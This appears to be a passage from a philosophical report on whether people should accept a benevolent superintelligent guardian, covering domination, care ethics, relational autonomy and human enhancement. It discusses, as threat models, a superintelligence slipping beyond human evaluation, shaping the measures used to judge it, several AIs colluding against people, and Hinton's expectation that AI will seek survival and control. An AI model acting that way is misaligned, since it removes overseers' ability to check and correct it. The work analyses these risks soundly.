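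Luck argues that people should want to be "optimally free", or as free as they can be while something could still stop them for the right reasons, rather than as free as possible. He describes two futures in which people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves and sink into luxury. Fearing that alien civilisations might threaten this luxury, they decide to strike first. In one future the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the other the AI can act against them, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although the AI dominates people in it.

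The example supports guardianship less than it seems to. The AI steps in to protect the aliens, and nearly everyone accepts force against an aggressor. Even Mill's rule allows it, since the rule only forbids interfering with adults for their own good. A guardian would overrule people for their own good, and the two futures don't show that people should want that. Luck also leaves out a future in which a human court or parliament could have stopped the attack, though he could reply that people corrupt enough to plan it would have corrupted those institutions too.

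Luck and Sparrow are closer than they first appear. Luck accepts that people would be less free under a friendly superintelligence but denies that this alone would make the outcome bad. He is also not particularly confident that such an AI would be the right kind of agent to hold this power. Sparrow admits there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. They disagree mainly about how much people lose when a good master dominates them, and neither offers a way to measure that loss.

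### A child who never grows up

Luck draws support from Gheaus (2020), who accepts in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* that parents dominate their children and argues that good care makes some of this unavoidable. Parents make many quick decisions while also living their own lives, and a father who chooses Sunday's outing to suit himself may choose one that does his daughter less good. Inspectors could catch him only by watching the family so closely that they destroyed the intimacy that children need. Parents must therefore have some power that they could misuse without anyone stopping them.

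But Gheaus finds this regrettable and would allow parents only as much of this power as adequate care requires. She would take away their right to shut other caring adults out of a child's life. Every child would form lasting ties with several carers, perhaps through compulsory day care or secular godparents, and no carer could exclude the others except for the child's sake. A teenager who had fallen out with her parents could turn to someone she already knew.

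Part of this defence would still hold if the child never grew up. Gheaus judges power over a child by whether it serves the child's interests, because a child lacks the authority to control how adults use it. She says the same standard suits people whose autonomy is permanently compromised. On this view, a carer could have a small amount of unchecked power over a man with advanced dementia for the rest of his life. Keeping that power small would matter more in his case, because he cannot outgrow a carer's mistakes as a child can expect to outgrow her parents'.

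The defence does not extend to adults who can run their own lives. They already have the authority that children lack, so they would need to control a guardian's power even if it served their interests well. Gheaus also thinks children have an interest in gaining the means to become autonomous and in deciding for themselves as far as they already can. A guardian that kept capable people as wards would set back both interests, even if it had no more power than a parent.

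An AI would probably need less unchecked power than a parent does. A mother needs rest, privacy and some say in how the family spends its weekends, whereas a machine could presumably work under constant inspection, though this would help only if the inspectors could understand what they saw. Gheaus remarks that children need affectionate human beings "rather than robots" to look after them, so an AI might not be able to offer the intimacy that excuses parents' power. Care ethicists, who start from the fact that everyone depends on others, would question whether to begin with unequal power at all.

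### Minds too different to check

Rost thinks humans might be unable to evaluate a superintelligent ruler, and that several safeguards would then fail together. In existing institutions the safeguards are fairly independent. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governor, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. Rost argues that theories of government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. On one influential view, a ruler is legitimate only if citizens can follow its reasons. It is accountable only if overseers can judge its performance, and it avoids dominating people only if they can contest what it does. A ruler that nobody can evaluate fails all three requirements at once.

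It matters why people cannot evaluate a superintelligence's reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit more crimes, but required warnings about its limitations. Nobody outside the company could see how the program reached its scores because the developer claimed trade secrecy. Rost calls this opacity, which disclosure or better tools could in principle cure. He uses incomprehensibility for reasoning that people could not follow even with full access to it. With effort, a reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion, but a superintelligence's reasons for a treaty might depend on mental operations that no human can perform. Rost concedes that engineers might solve the problem if it turned out to be opacity.

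People could also judge the guardian by its results. A patient can tell that her pain has gone without understanding the surgery. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI rule. But Rost worries that a superintelligence could shape the measures people used to judge it, and could change the world so much that nobody knew what would have happened without it. People would still know whether they were hungry, but they could hardly check a claim that the guardian had prevented three pandemics.

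Rost considers the objection that his framework guarantees its result, because he applies democratic standards to a ruler whose mind its subjects by definition cannot understand. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards, which would not happen if the outcome were guaranteed. He adds that a failure may reflect a limit of the theory rather than a fault in the AI. The mixed results are weak evidence, since people could in principle understand every institution he tested. Rost also calls a gap in ability "radical" only when it is wide enough to disable oversight, so oversight fails under a radical gap by definition. His explanation of why safeguards would fail together is still useful, but it leaves open whether a superintelligence would be beyond checking on every subject or only on some.

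### A guardian bound by rules

The usual republican remedy for domination is law. Nora has a remedy once a court will stop Torvald, whatever he feels about her. People could write equally strict rules for an AI guardian, but would need a way to enforce them. The same problem arises on a much smaller scale with personal AI advisers, which someone might use to manipulate their users. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that his proposed design should rule out outside interference "if honored". A court could fine a company that broke such a rule, but could do little to a superintelligence that controlled the police.

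Rost considers how a superintelligence might come to obey rules it could break. It might really want to accept limits, but ensuring that is the original problem of giving an AI the right motives. Engineers might build it so that it could not get around the limits, though nobody has shown how to do this at that level of ability. It might be too weak to get around them, but then it would hardly be a superintelligence. He adds that it might decide through its own reasoning to accept correction, because governing well requires people's trust. People would then be safe for as long as it kept reasoning that way. He also expects the mandate of such a capable guardian to keep expanding.

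### A guardian that could not want to interfere

Sparrow accepts that people could stay free beside an AI designed so that it could never want to act against their interests. He does not think they would be free beside an AI that could want to but never will, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. He admits that such cases push republican intuitions to their limits, and he wonders whether a machine incapable of such a desire would count as an agent at all. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents.

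Fixing the guardian's desires would move power to whoever decided what humanity's interests were. If the engineers could revise those desires later, they would be in control. If nobody could revise them, people might have no master in Pettit's sense, because they would not be subject to anyone's will. But they could still be unable to leave the arrangement, and they would have to live with the designers' idea of what was good for them. Sparrow warns that this fixed idea could stop matching what people came to want.

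Designing a mind this way might also wrong the AI. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers AIs that are roughly as sophisticated as humans, matter morally, desire only to serve, and enjoy it. He argues that making such an AI would still impair its autonomy, because everything it wanted would derive from what somebody else wanted. He compares such an AI to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. Unlike a servant, a guardian would sometimes refuse people what they wanted, but Bales thinks that creating an AI only to promote the good would impair its autonomy too.

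Bales considers this a strong reason against creating such AIs, though one that other reasons might outweigh and that does not apply if the AI has no moral status. If the AI does have moral status, people would secure their own freedom by taking away the guardian's. Sparrow describes the same difficulty from the human side as "a profound tension between AI's freedom and our own".

### Guardians that check each other

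Rost suggests that any workable proposal would need several AIs that check one another, so that none has uncontrolled power. This is an old republican idea. Pettit thinks that a state will probably be able to single out citizens it dislikes unless it divides power among bodies that check one another, including independent courts. Similarly, three superintelligences with different aims might each be able to stop the other two from mistreating people, so that none could interfere at will.

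Pettit has defended the idea of checking power against a similar worry. Kolodny objects that if the people as a whole can control the state, nothing controls the people, who could then dominate any individual. Pettit replies that the people are more like a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting, suing and protesting, than a body that can adopt any plan it likes. Similarly, drivers collectively avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules give them no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

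This reply would not cover a group of superintelligences, which could presumably talk to one another, invent new plans and work out whether the others would keep to them. By Pettit's standard, the group would dominate people once each member knew that the others would back it, but not merely because the members might combine. People might not be able to tell from outside when the members had gained that knowledge.

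Countries have depended on rivalry between stronger powers for their survival. Poland survived for much of the eighteenth century partly because Russia, Prussia and Austria were wary of one another's gains, but it had little control over that rivalry. The three powers then agreed on how to divide Poland, and by 1795 they had taken all of it.

People would be in a stronger position if they took part in the checking themselves. In Gheaus's proposal, a child who is unhappy with one carer can go to another, without having to be as strong as either. People might similarly have the right to dismiss one AI and turn to another, with the remaining AIs bound to enforce their choice. This would work only while the AIs stayed independent and at least one of them was willing to take the people's side. People would still not be the AIs' equals, but domination comes in degrees, and a guardian would have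 less power over wards who could replace it.

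## Whether permanent dependence is degrading: care ethics and relational autonomy

People who could replace their guardian would have some protection against bad treatment. Many would object to lifelong wardship even if that protection were perfect, because they find it degrading for an adult to be looked after and overruled until death. Yet some people already depend on others for everything throughout their lives, and those who love them often deny that this is degrading.

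### Treated as less than an adult

Imagine a healthy woman of forty who lives with her parents. They choose her doctor, manage her money and send away boyfriends they think unsuitable. They are usually right, and she is content. Her friends might still say that she has never become an adult, that nobody treats her word as final, and that she can't have much self-respect if she puts up with it. *The Politics of Dignity* connects this kind of complaint with responsibility. Ordinary adults are responsible for their choices in a way that young children are not, so a young adult can demand respect from elders who still treat her like a child.

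In *The Decent Society* (1996), the philosopher Avishai Margalit calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people. He says an institution humiliates someone if it gives her a sound reason to think her self-respect injured, whether or not she feels humiliated. The woman's contentment therefore doesn't settle whether her treatment is humiliating, and neither would the contentment of a whole population of wards.

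Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, quotes Margalit's three senses of humiliation: treating people as if they were not human, making them lose basic control, and rejecting them from the "Family of Man". Margalit thinks the three are closely linked, but Lukes replies that each can occur without the others. A kind AI guardian could be an example. It would take away people's control over some vital matters, but it need not treat them as animals, and if it overruled everyone alike, it would not reject anyone from the human family. Lukes also mentions the European club in George Orwell's novel *Burmese Days*, which excludes everyone who is not white. An AI guardian that answered to nobody would leave all humans outside the equivalent of that club.

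In *Decent equality and freedom* (1997), a postscript to the book, Margalit added that how humiliating coercion is depends partly on what it communicates. A guardian that banned everyone from making new pathogens might be telling people only that pathogens are dangerous, much as a speed limit signals a dangerous road. If it cancelled a woman's engagement, it would be telling her that she could not judge the man for herself.

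Margalit also holds that old age and disability humiliate people only metaphorically, because they are natural conditions of life. People would be less clever than their ruler only because somebody had built a superintelligence and somebody had let it rule. They could have a complaint against those decisions even if their own limitations were a natural condition that gave them none.

Lukes's hardest question for Margalit is who decides, when people disagree, whether a reason for feeling humiliated is sound. Margalit would presume that vulnerable minorities are right about how others treat them. This presumption gives no answer if the vulnerable group is all of humanity, since some wards would feel humiliated and others well looked after.

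A guardian's motives may also matter. Fox (2019) argues that paternalism insults people by failing to recognise their authority over their own lives, but that real concern for them lessens the insult and partly excuses the person who interferes. The parents of the forty-year-old are less to blame than a brother who controls her because he enjoys it, but she has no more say over her life under them than she would under him. Fox also warns paternalists against being carried away by their own good intentions.

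### Dependence as a normal condition

Care ethicists start from relationships in which people look after one another, rather than from agreements between independent equals. Eva Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) is one of the main works in this tradition. Her later paper *Loves Labor revisited* (2002) describes dependency as "not exceptional but integral to human life". Everyone begins as a baby, most people fall ill, and many become frail. On this view, needing care does not keep someone from being a full adult.

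Kittay's daughter Sesha has cerebral palsy, a severe intellectual disability and seizures. She cannot speak, read, or walk without help, and she loves music, bathing and good food. Kittay writes in *Equality, Dignity and Disability* that when Sesha moved to a group home at thirty-two, the director saw staff wheeling her down a corridor from the bathroom, wrapped in a towel. The towel covered her completely, but the director thought that bringing her through a shared part of the house was an affront to her dignity. The director had an equipment room further back turned into a bedroom and moved Sesha into it.

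Sesha may not have minded the corridor, and may be unable to feel embarrassed, so Kittay asks what the director was protecting. If dignity depends on the power to make rational choices, as Kant thought, Sesha might have none to lose. Kittay is sure that Sesha does have dignity to lose, and concludes that it must have another source. The director later told Kittay about a state institution where she had worked in about 1960. Staff there marched ten or twelve naked men at a time into a large room and hosed them down.

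Kittay argues that dignity comes from relationships of care. Nobody survives infancy without someone's care, so each of us is "some mother's child", whether or not the carer was a woman or a relative. Carers have worth of their own, and their devotion gives worth to the child, so anyone who hurts the child also wrongs the carer.

Kittay accepts that, on this account, a newborn did not yet have equal dignity if no one at all would have been willing to care for it, though it may have had a lesser kind that belongs to the whole species. Most people would say that leaving such a baby to die wrongs it as much as abandoning any other baby would. Kittay is more convincing about why total dependence is compatible with dignity than about where dignity comes from.

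She also draws on Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). MacIntyre argues that people learn to reason for themselves only because others first look after them for years, so even the most self-reliant adults owe their independence to having been cared for. He describes communities as networks of giving and receiving, in which people often repay the help they received by helping someone else. For example, a man whose mother nursed him through measles may later nurse his own son rather than her.

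The legal theorist Martha Fineman argues that vulnerability is universal and constant, because anyone's body, job, family or bank can fail. How well people recover depends heavily on the institutions around them. She concludes that governments should stop treating the need for help as a personal failing. Her argument strongly supports providing hospitals, schools and pensions, which a superintelligence could do very well, but people can have these things without giving anyone the power to overrule them.

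### Relationships that build autonomy and relationships that rule it out

Relational autonomy is the view that people form and sustain the ability to govern their lives through relationships with others. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar gathered much of the early work on it in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes causal versions of the view from constitutive ones.

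On the causal version, relationships help or hinder people in becoming autonomous. A girl learns to make up her own mind by arguing with her parents, teachers and friends. A guardian that gave everyone a patient tutor could be very good for autonomy in this sense.

A superintelligent guardian could also harm people without meaning to. The philosopher Paul Benson imagines an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her temperament as a mental illness. She can still reason well, but because she trusts him and respects the science behind his judgement, she stops believing that her own is worth anything. A superintelligence that had been right for fifty years would be even harder to doubt than the husband. It might reply that people had been overconfident, and the philosopher Carolyn McLeod does hold that self-trust supports autonomy only if it is justified. We would therefore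 need to know how able people really were to tell whether the guardian had damaged them or corrected their overconfidence.

On the constitutive version of relational autonomy, some relationships are part of what autonomy is, and others rule it out. The philosopher Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person must actually have power over the important matters in her life. Medieval serfs who lived under a lord's protection lacked autonomy because the lord controlled their everyday lives, and a kinder lord would not have changed this. Oshana says that a wife who defers to her husband in everything lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient".

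On Oshana's version, a guardian can be objectionable even if it harms nobody and its wards wholeheartedly approve of it. How objectionable it is depends on what it controls, since a guardian that could only veto new pathogens would leave most people in charge of most of their lives. Oshana also thinks a newly released prisoner is autonomous even if he would rather go back, so people who missed their guardian after it had gone could still be governing themselves.

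Critics object that it is disrespectful to tell a woman that her circumstances deprive her of autonomy when she has thought about them and accepts them. Andrea Westlund compares two women who accept a subordinate place in a fundamentalist community. She counts one of them as autonomous because that woman is prepared to answer people who criticise her way of life. By this standard, a ward who could defend the guardianship against its opponents would also be autonomous.

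Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, warns that the constitutive version could in practice expose oppressed people to paternalism. Autonomy is supposed to protect people from paternalism. If oppression itself makes people less autonomous, they have less protection from anyone who wants to make decisions for them. An AI guardian could reason that its wards are not autonomous because it controls their lives, and that it therefore has less reason to defer to them. Khader prefers to say that people in such conditions lack opportunities. On this description, the wards can still complain about what the guardian has taken from them, and the guardian cannot use their loss to justify taking more.

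### Care as a form of control

Many disabled activists distrust the language of care. Kittay (2011), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, quotes several of them. Michael Oliver argued that economic, political and social forces, rather than bodily limitations, make disabled people dependent. The British Council of Organisations of Disabled People blamed the idea that disabled people needed to be "looked after" for turning many of them into passive recipients of professional help that mainly benefited the professionals' careers.

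Judy Heumann, a founder of the independent living movement, said independence means making one's own decisions, not doing things without physical help. A woman who cannot dress herself is independent in this sense if she decides when to get up, what to wear and who helps her. People in the movement therefore campaigned for the means to hire their own assistants, whom they could train and dismiss.

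Kittay grants much of this. She observes that people also depend on farmers but rarely meet them, whereas a carer shares the disabled person's home and controls small details of her day. This can be oppressive, especially if the disabled person has to plead for help. But Kittay thinks that an ideal of independence built on choice leaves out people like Sesha, whom no ramp or anti-discrimination law could make independent. It also hides the people who do the washing and dressing, because an assistant who only carries out someone else's will has little independence of her own. Kittay suspects that governments praise independence partly because it saves money, and points out that the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 cites the billions of dollars that dependency costs as a problem.

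Kittay thinks dependence can also bring people closer together. She recalls an interview with the comedian Richard Pryor, who had multiple sclerosis and called it the best thing that had ever happened to him. He had never trusted anyone before, but once he could not cross a room without help, he had to learn to trust people.

Kittay and the activists disagree more about Sesha than about adults who can make their own decisions. Neither would let an assistant choose a lawyer's clothes just because the lawyer uses a wheelchair. *Democracy's Dignity* (2012) argues that dignity forbids both neglecting people's basic needs and treating them paternalistically. Kittay's defence of care therefore gives little support to a guardian that overrules capable people. It would matter a great deal, though, if people became as helpless beside a superintelligence as Sesha is beside her carers.

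### AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to make AI care about people, as he explained in a talk in Las Vegas in August 2025 (Rogelberg 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He expects any intelligent AI to try to stay alive and gain more control, and he doubts that people could restrain it by force. His model is a mother and her baby, the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, he has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but believes that more powerful AI is coming anyway.

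21stCenTech's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns AI Developers To Give The Technology "Motherly Instincts"* reports why Hinton prefers a mother to an assistant as the model for AI. People can dismiss an assistant, he said, but "you can't fire your mother, thankfully". Disabled activists fought for the power to dismiss their carers, and Hinton is thankful that people would not have that power over an AI mother. Babies are better off without it, since many would dismiss their mothers over care they need but dislike. But children grow up and move out, and a court can remove a child from a dangerous mother. People under Hinton's AI mother would need some equivalent of both, or they would remain in her care permanently, whatever she did.

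A baby controls its mother only in a limited way. It cries, she can't bear it, and she works out what it wants. This gets the baby milk and a clean nappy but no say in where the family lives. A superintelligence that responded to people in this way would be attentive to their distress, but it would still decide what they were distressed about and what to do.

Hinton's critics mostly object to the proposal for reasons other than the indignity of dependence. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls it sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. She prefers rules that hold AI companies accountable. She cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal feelings depend on hormones and brain mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could only simulate care and might stop when its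 incentives changed. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* doubts that a maternal instinct exists, though it notes that Hinton also mentioned the social pressure on mothers to look after their children.

These are mainly reasons to doubt that anyone could build an AI mother. Thagard's is the most serious, although Hinton needs an AI that reliably cares what happens to people, and whether that requires a body like ours is an open question. According to Boran, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagrees with Hinton because she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection would apply even if Hinton's plan worked perfectly, because people would be safe and loved but have only the agency of infants.

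### A carer who was never a child

Kittay suggests that humans put so much effort into caring for dependants probably because their own childhoods are so long. A nurse has been a child, has probably been ill, and expects to be old. A superintelligence would never have been a child, though people would have created it and it would have learned much of what it knows from their writing. It might still be good at caring for people, since it could learn more about hunger from millions of accounts than a well-fed nurse will ever know.

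The difference matters more for how carers use their power. A doctor who helps write the rules for nursing homes may end up living under them, which gives her a reason to consider how residents would experience them. A superintelligence would never be a ward under its own rules, so it would lack the self-interest that helps restrain human carers and would have to rely entirely on its concern for people.

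Kittay's account of dignity also depends on who the carer is. She thinks a carer puts aside her own wishes for the sake of the dependant, and the carer's worth passes to the person she looks after. If an AI has no wishes and no moral worth, it has nothing to put aside or pass on. People would still be "some mother's child" as long as human parents brought them up, but it is less clear what Kittay should say about a generation raised entirely by machines. If the AI does have moral worth, people would have to consider its interests as well as their own. Kittay would object to treating it as a mere instrument of their comfort, just as she would object to treating a nurse that way.

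Finally, it is hard to see what people could give a superintelligence in return. Kittay writes that Sesha reciprocates, "but not in the same coin", with her joy and her love. A superintelligence might get a similar kind of return if it enjoyed seeing people happy, as a mother enjoys her baby's smile. But a cat also repays its owner by being pleasant to have around, so this kind of return would not distinguish people's position from a pet's.

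MacIntyre's network of giving and receiving suggests that people would not have to return the AI's care if they could pass it on to one another. They could do so only if the AI left some of the caring to them. If it nursed every patient, taught every child and comforted every widow better than any human could, people would have little to offer each other, even if it never overruled anyone.

### When dependence degrades

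These arguments suggest four conditions that make dependence more likely to degrade someone. An observer could check for each of them, at least roughly:

- **No voice.** Complaints by the dependant, or by someone acting for her, never change what the carer does.
- **No reciprocity.** She has no chance to give anyone something they need or value.
- **No respected choices.** The carer overrules decisions that she is able to make, and never lets one stand that it considers a mistake.
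- **No way to change carers.** Neither she nor anyone acting for her can move her to a different carer if the present one objects.

In the table's third case, the generous one, a single guardian consults people, lets them decide most things, and stops them only when it expects serious harm.

| | Sesha in a good home | A pampered cat | A well-kept humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Others notice and complain for her | The owner may notice distress | The guardian listens, but nobody can make it |
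| Reciprocity | Joy and love | Company | Care for one another, if the guardian leaves room |
| Respected choices | Those she is able to make | Where to sleep, but not whether to breed | Most private ones |
| Changing carers | Her family can look for another home | Only if the owner gives it away | None |

Sesha needs a great deal of help from other people to avoid these conditions. According to the New York Review of Books, she cannot tell anyone where it hurts when she is ill, so somebody has to notice. The title of Kittay's chapter about raising her, "Not My Way, Sesha. Your Way. Slowly", describes one way a carer can respect someone who cannot talk. The men in the institution of 1960 may have had disabilities no worse than hers, but staff who hosed them down in groups were hardly listening to them or respecting their choices. The comparison shows that lifelong dependence need not be degrading,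 but can become so through the way other people handle it.

The cat has little voice and no way to leave, yet few people think a well-loved cat lives a degraded life. Kittay believes that animals have a dignity suited to their own form of life, so respecting a tiger may mean giving it room to roam and hunt. A cat with a warm house and a garden to stalk in loses little by having no say in the household's finances. A woman kept in the same comfort would lose a great deal, because she could have used that say. The four conditions must therefore reflect the dependant's abilities. Care that is excellent for Sesha would degrade most adults, and people who became an AI's pets would lose more than the cat does by having no say.

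Humanity in the third column would avoid most of the conditions, so its life need not be degrading from day to day, but it would clearly meet the last one. That condition alone may not make dependence degrading, since someone in a remote village is not degraded by having only one doctor. But if people could not change guardians, only the guardian's goodwill would secure their voice and their choices, which is the complaint about domination again. A guardian that could safely ignore people might also miss its own mistakes because, as Khader argues, those who live under an arrangement are often the best at seeing what is wrong with it.

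Judging care by what the dependant can do also creates a loophole. If people lost the habit of running their own affairs, the guardian could respect every choice they were still able to make while leaving them very few. Cats descend from wild animals that lived without owners, yet few people now think feeding a cat insults it. An observer would therefore have to judge the care by what people could do with a good education and plenty of practice, rather than by what they could still do after several generations of being looked after.

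## Human enhancement as a way out

Education and practice can improve people's mental abilities only as far as the human brain allows. Enhancement, which uses biological, electronic or computational means, might improve them further. Parents can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence, surgeons have put implants into the brains of paralysed people, and neuroscientists have mapped the complete brain of a fly.

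### How much ability would be enough

If the capacity for self-government is a threshold, people would need only enough ability to run human affairs safely in a world that contains superintelligence. They would need to match the strongest AI if self-government kept getting harder as that AI became more capable, or if only equal ability would let them enforce their refusals.

Not everyone would have to reach the lower target. Most citizens cannot tell whether a nuclear reactor is safe, so they rely on engineers who can. A few thousand people able to judge a pathogen experiment, or to find the trap in an AI-drafted treaty, might be enough if everyone else had good reason to trust them. The guardian would still have to give up its control over humans.

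*Autonomy and Enhancement* (Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) gives a reason to improve people's minds even if they never reach either target. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy is. Followers of Kant connect it with acting on moral reasons that apply to everyone, while followers of Harry Frankfurt connect it with harmony between what someone wants and what she wants to want. Schaefer and his co-authors observe that the main accounts all give an important place to reasoning, meaning drawing valid conclusions, understanding the facts and examining claims critically. An addict who wants to stop, for example, has to notice that her desires conflict before she can work out what to do about it.

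They also point out that deception and brainwashing reduce autonomy by interfering with reasoning. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had. Later studies found that more intelligent people were better at resisting this pressure. Schaefer and his co-authors conclude that improving people's reasoning, whether through education or technology, will generally make them more autonomous.

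This seems to imply that less intelligent people are less autonomous, and that others may therefore decide for them. Schaefer and colleagues reply that when someone has low autonomy, others should generally help raise it rather than take over the person's decisions. If an AI guardian could improve people's reasoning, it would need a good explanation for overruling them instead. It might answer that it was doing both, as parents do, and that people needed protection while their reasoning improved. Schaefer and colleagues also accept that reasoning is not enough by itself. A prisoner, for example, can be brilliant and still be unable to leave his prison.

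### Choosing embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body and usually get several embryos. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence by adding up the small statistical associations of thousands of genetic variants with the trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score for implantation. No genes are edited, so the couple could have had the same child without screening, but selection improves the odds of having a more intelligent child.

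The average gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is roughly

gain = *k* × *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and *k* is how many standard deviations the best embryo typically stands above the average. With ten embryos, *k* is about 1.54.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed that predicted IQ varies among embryos with a standard deviation (*s*) of 7.5 points, which gives a gain of 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten. They expected selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years, with larger effects building up over several generations. Genetic scores have turned out to be weaker than they assumed. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimated that the best score available in 2016 would gain about 3 points from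 ten embryos and that the ceiling was about 9.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a lower maximum, about 6 points. Siblings differ genetically only half as much as strangers do, and the essay cites a large sibling study which implied that even an ideal score of this type would explain only 14% of the variation in IQ. It adds that when one person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the results differ by 8 points on average. Defenders of newer commercial scores answer that short, noisy tests make genetic prediction look worse than it is. After correcting for this, the makers of one score report a result among siblings that implies an *s* of about 4.75.

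| Embryos to choose from | Gain with the 2014 assumption | Gain with a strong commercial score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 12 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 24 points | 15 points |

A hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain from ten, and ten is already optimistic for most couples.

In the autumn of 2026 the New York company Nucleus Genomics announced that its AI could find a 14-point IQ gap between embryos. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) explains that this is the gap between the best and worst embryos in a batch, and that one outside analysis put the advantage over an average embryo nearer 5 points. The company's figure is for ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If the best and worst are equally far from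 the average, that figure implies an advantage of about 7 points, as in the table. The test costs about $6,000 on top of IVF.

Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, quotes a statement from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine that current evidence does not support the "predictive accuracy, safety, or clinical value" of screening embryos with genetic scores. Porneso adds that researchers built most scores from data on people of European ancestry, so they predict less well for everyone else. He also thinks the method is poorly suited to infertile couples, because it needs at least five embryos and works better with ten.

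If everyone gained 7 IQ points, people with an IQ above 145 would be about four times as common, assuming the usual bell curve. That might be enough to supply the few thousand experts of the lower target. But only about 2% of American babies are conceived through IVF. If all their parents chose the best of ten embryos, the average IQ of the whole generation would rise by about a seventh of a point.

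Children also take a long time to grow up. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* recounts that in 2021 the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected with a polygenic score. ChatGPT was released the next year, and the child will not be an adult until the late 2030s. A developer that released a new AI model every three months would release about a hundred in a human generation of twenty-five years.

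Some people hope to shorten the time between generations through *iterated embryo selection*, a technique Shulman first described in 2009. Scientists would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the cycle without anyone being born in between. In theory, this could raise intelligence by several standard deviations, each equal to 15 IQ points. The main obstacle is that nobody can yet make usable human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Even if they could, genetic scores based on ordinary people might predict poorly for embryos unlike anyone who has ever lived, and the final embryo would still need about twenty years to become an adult. Editing many genes at once would be another route, but SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* quotes Jonathan Anomaly of the testing company Herasight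 saying that this "may be quite a few years away".

### Brain implants

An implant could enhance people who are already adults. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes a brain implant that surgeons fit into the skull. A robot threads fine electrodes into the brain, and software translates the activity they record into commands for a computer. As Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company announced in November 2026 that American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell the device. More than thirty people had taken part in its earlier studies.

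Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies for people who are paralysed or have lost their speech, and a planned one for people with severe vision loss, but none for making healthy people cleverer.

Implants now carry information out of the brain at speeds approaching those of hands and voices. In 2024 Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Neuralink's staff reached about 10 with an ordinary mouse. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco used implants to decode intended speech at 62 and 78 words a minute from two women who could no longer talk intelligibly. Conversation usually runs at around 150. Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, describes the newest systems as approaching natural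 speed.

These results are wonderful for the patients, but they restore abilities that most people already have. Musk's larger hope, which Vance describes in *The Merge*, is that humans and machines will become one. That would require a link that is much faster than speech and carries information into the brain as well as out.

Even then, people's judgement might not improve. Suppose a minister has to decide whether to accept a 4,000-page treaty, and an implant puts the whole text into her memory in a second. She still has to work out how page 212 interacts with page 3,105, and her brain does that no faster than before. Most adults already carry a phone with access to more medical knowledge than any doctor has, but they do not choose treatments as well as doctors do.

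The implant could instead connect her to an AI that analysed the treaty and sent her its conclusion. Her decisions would improve, but she would be trusting an adviser she could not check, much as if it had emailed her. This might be worse than an email if the conclusion felt like her own thought, because she would be less likely to question it. A faster link would enhance her judgement only if it improved her reasoning, and nobody has shown how an implant could do that.

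### Copying a brain into a computer

Brain emulation is the most ambitious route. Scientists would reproduce a person's brain in software, in enough detail that the software thought and behaved like that person.

To emulate a person's brain, they would first have to scan it. In the usual proposal, they preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices with electron microscopes and trace every neuron and connection. This produces a wiring map called a connectome. Next they would have to model how strongly each connection acts and how it changes as the person learns, because the connectome does not show either. Finally, they would run the model on a computer and connect it to a real or simulated body.

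Scanning has advanced furthest. Hundreds of scientists took six years to map a fruit fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, according to MIT's McGovern Institute. The neuroscientist Philip Shiu used the map to build a simplified simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has about a million times as many as a fly, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025).

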